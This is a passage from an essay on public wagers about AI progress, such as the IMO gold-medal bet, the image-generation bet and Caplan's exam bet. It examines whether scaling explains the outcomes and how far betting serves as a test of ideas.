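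A more famous wager shows how much the outcome of a bet depends on the choice of measure. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that a set of raw materials would become cheaper, and Simon won. In 1995 Ehrlich and Steve Schneider offered him fifteen new bets, on trends such as AIDS deaths, fisheries and cropland, and he refused them all. According to Bet On It's *Truth Serum*, a later study by Pierre Desroches, Vincent Geloso and Joanna Szurmak found that Ehrlich and Schneider would have won eleven of these bets and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. Simon had wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy and food supply. He would have won nearly all of those bets, with skin cancer the exception.

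Simon's view of the world could have been equally right or wrong in both cases. Similarly, someone betting on AI in 2025 could have won by picking five medium-length image prompts, or lost by picking a stage full of one-armed people and five-legged dogs.

A bet also compares only the two people who made it. Yudkowsky beat Christiano, but both thought a gold medal unlikely. A reader of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* posted an estimate of 30%, which scored 0.9 bits better than Yudkowsky's 16%, almost as large as Yudkowsky's margin over Christiano. Another reader reported buying against the medal on Manifold at 58% and pushing the price down to 40%. The market was thin and used play money, and that trader complained that the bet would tie up his money for years, so the price may not have meant much. But the debate's best-known participants were not its best forecasters on this question. Christiano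 said he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual view and his own estimate to be nearer 50%.

### Whether scale won the bets

None of the settled bets required a particular method. Alexander could choose any image model, and a hand-built theorem prover could have won for Yudkowsky. Marcus's rejected 2022 offer came closer to testing scale, because it applied only if GPT-4 was basically the old design with more data. Explaining the wins requires knowing how the systems worked, and their developers have published only part of that.

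The Olympiad results give scaling proponents a good case. In 2024 the leading systems combined neural networks with symbolic tools. AlphaProof searched for proofs that a formal checker could verify. A reader of *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* pointed to a program that combined AlphaGeometry with Wu's method, an algebraic procedure for proving geometry theorems. The combined program solved 27 of 30 Olympiad geometry problems, compared with 25.9 for an average gold medalist. If mathematics at this level required explicit symbolic tools, such systems should have stayed ahead.

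Instead, a language model that worked without tools and wrote ordinary prose reached a gold-medal score the next year. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes Alexander Wei as saying that OpenAI had not relied on "narrow, task-specific methodology". Wei worked for the company, and outsiders can't check how the model was trained. But the published proofs look like the work of a general language model, and Google's system also wrote in prose.

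Wei credited reinforcement learning and extra computing while the model is answering. Whether these count as scaling depends on the definition. Both use more computing, and a scaling proponent who expects bigger models plus ordinary engineering to succeed can reasonably claim them as support. But reinforcement learning also changes what the network learns to do, from predicting existing text to producing answers that earn a reward.

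Caplan's true-or-false exam questions led GPT-4 to give its verdict first and its reasons afterwards. In 2023, a reader of his results suggested that it might help to ask for the relevant points, then the inferences from them, and only then the verdict, because a model of that kind can work through a problem only in the text it writes. Later models such as o1 learned to reason at length before answering, without needing such instructions. A network of the same size can do better on the same exam by reasoning first, so a better grade doesn't show that the network got bigger.

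The image bet had a similar mixture of causes. A reader commenting on one of Marcus's essays explained that DALL-E had learned to match captions to pictures, which a system can often do while ignoring word order. Imagen processed prompts with a large language model trained on ordinary text, where word order matters much more. This supports Alexander's 2022 prediction that a slightly better language model would fix most of the errors, but the improvement came from a different kind of training as well as from size. It did not require the hand-written grammatical trees that Marcus thought were missing.

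Marcus defines the question more narrowly. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten that appears to be his, he describes his main claim of 2022 as "pure scaling of training data would not solve hallucinations and reasoning", which he thinks still holds. Another commenter replied that current models easily handle the examples he once used to show that GPT-2 couldn't reason. Both can be right, because extra training data was not the only improvement made to those models.

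The Olympiad result supports Marcus on that narrow claim, since OpenAI mentioned more than data in its own explanation. But in 2022 he also gave an 80% chance that AGI would need symbols, and the result doesn't support that view.

His better evidence comes from the ARC puzzles. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly improves a program for the single puzzle it is working on, the defining theme of that year's contest. The contest had moved to a harder set of puzzles, and the best of 1,455 teams scored 24%. Knoop and Chollet had argued in 2024 that deep learning needed this kind of help. In an announcement for a research meeting in October 2026, ARC Prize described the leading AI systems as "increasingly neither purely deep learning nor purely symbolic". The organization exists partly to promote that combination, so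 this is more a statement of its view than independent confirmation.

By 2026 Marcus could also point to the notes GPT-6 Astra kept in code while playing games and the programs it wrote to draw difficult pictures. However, his best examples come from systems that have not yet decided a bet. Astra came out after all five bets had met their terms, and OpenAI's gold-medal model worked without tools. According to their developers, the systems that settled the bets were neural networks that improved through size, data and changes in training.

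Alexander would not necessarily treat a hybrid as a defeat. In his Astral Codex Ten essay, he writes that the planning that image models lack might emerge from scaling and training, developers might add it by hand, or both might happen. If planning added by hand fits Alexander's theory and symbols learned by a network fit Marcus's, many future systems will fit both. To distinguish the theories with a bet, the two men would have to agree in advance on what each theory rules out, for example by betting on a system with no code tools and no separate planner.

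### Betting as a test of ideas

Caplan argues in *Truth Serum* that a bet has force because both sides agreed beforehand on what counts, so the loser looks ridiculous if he later claims to have really won. Under his Bettor's Oath, which Metaculus reproduces, a person whose claim is challenged agrees to bet on it, refine it or take it back. By this standard, an offer that nobody accepts can still be useful if it leads someone to state a claim more carefully. Caplan thinks this happened to Ehrlich, whose fifteen proposed bets were far milder than his famous warnings.

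The AI bets give this argument some support. Christiano looked up old exams because he was trying to find a bet, and then raised his forecast for 2025 from under 4% to 8%. Barnett, however, looked through the MATH problems only after he had bet money on them, so neither offering the bet nor making it led him to check in time. He also disliked the suggestion that he owed readers an argument along with his bet. He thought people would bet less if each bet required hours of explanation. That is probably true, but writing an argument might have exposed his mistake.

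Vitor defends betting more modestly, comparing his bet with Alexander to the playful, exploratory phase of scientific research, in which people try to make an intuition a bit more precise. He called it a sloppy bet but thought it still provided "some sort of signal". Marcus objects that it is probably a mistake to want a single test to settle anything, because a system can reach a right answer in many ways. He made the same point in 2022, when he told Alexander to look at whether a kind of failure persists rather than whether a particular prompt still fails.

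Marcus is right that five pictures can't establish a general ability, but Vitor never claimed they could. The bet did show that Vitor had been too pessimistic about whether models could produce a particular kind of picture by a particular date, and he accepted that. Marcus's objection also applies to failures. We can't learn much about why a model failed from one bad picture of a five-legged dog, so the larger tests with hundreds of prompts are more useful than either man's examples. Marcus seems to have followed the same reasoning in his bet with Brundage, where both agreed that success on eight varied tasks, rather than one, would be strong evidence of generality.

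Failing an easy test is more informative than passing one. An AI that can't play chess at all is unlikely to match people at everything, but Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 and could do little else. Bettors who choose an easy test because they expect AI to fail it may therefore learn much less from a success than from a failure.

One success can still be an early sign of others. After the Olympiad results, Litt warned against reading too much into them, because contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years and requires long-term planning (quoted in Willison 2025). He was right that the medals didn't show that AI could do such research, but seven months later he expected to lose his own bet about research papers. Treating the medals as weak but real evidence of what was coming would have worked better than setting them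 aside because they didn't prove it.

Before his Olympiad bet was settled, Vassar emailed his opponent to ask how winning such bets could change people's minds. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, the opponent replied that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had recently named reasoning as the area where people were still better than GPT-4. The opponent thought few fundamental obstacles would remain once AI could beat people at mathematics. This assumes that skeptics would accept mathematics as a stand-in for reasoning in general, but Marcus did not.

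The bettors themselves have been easier to persuade. Barnett shortened his timelines, Caplan admitted that his reliance on base rates had failed, and Litt changed his forecast, all before their deadlines. Vitor also changed his mind, though he said only slightly. How much the betting contributed is less clear. Caplan might never have graded a second exam without $500 at stake, but Litt had been testing AI models for years and would probably have noticed the improvement anyway.
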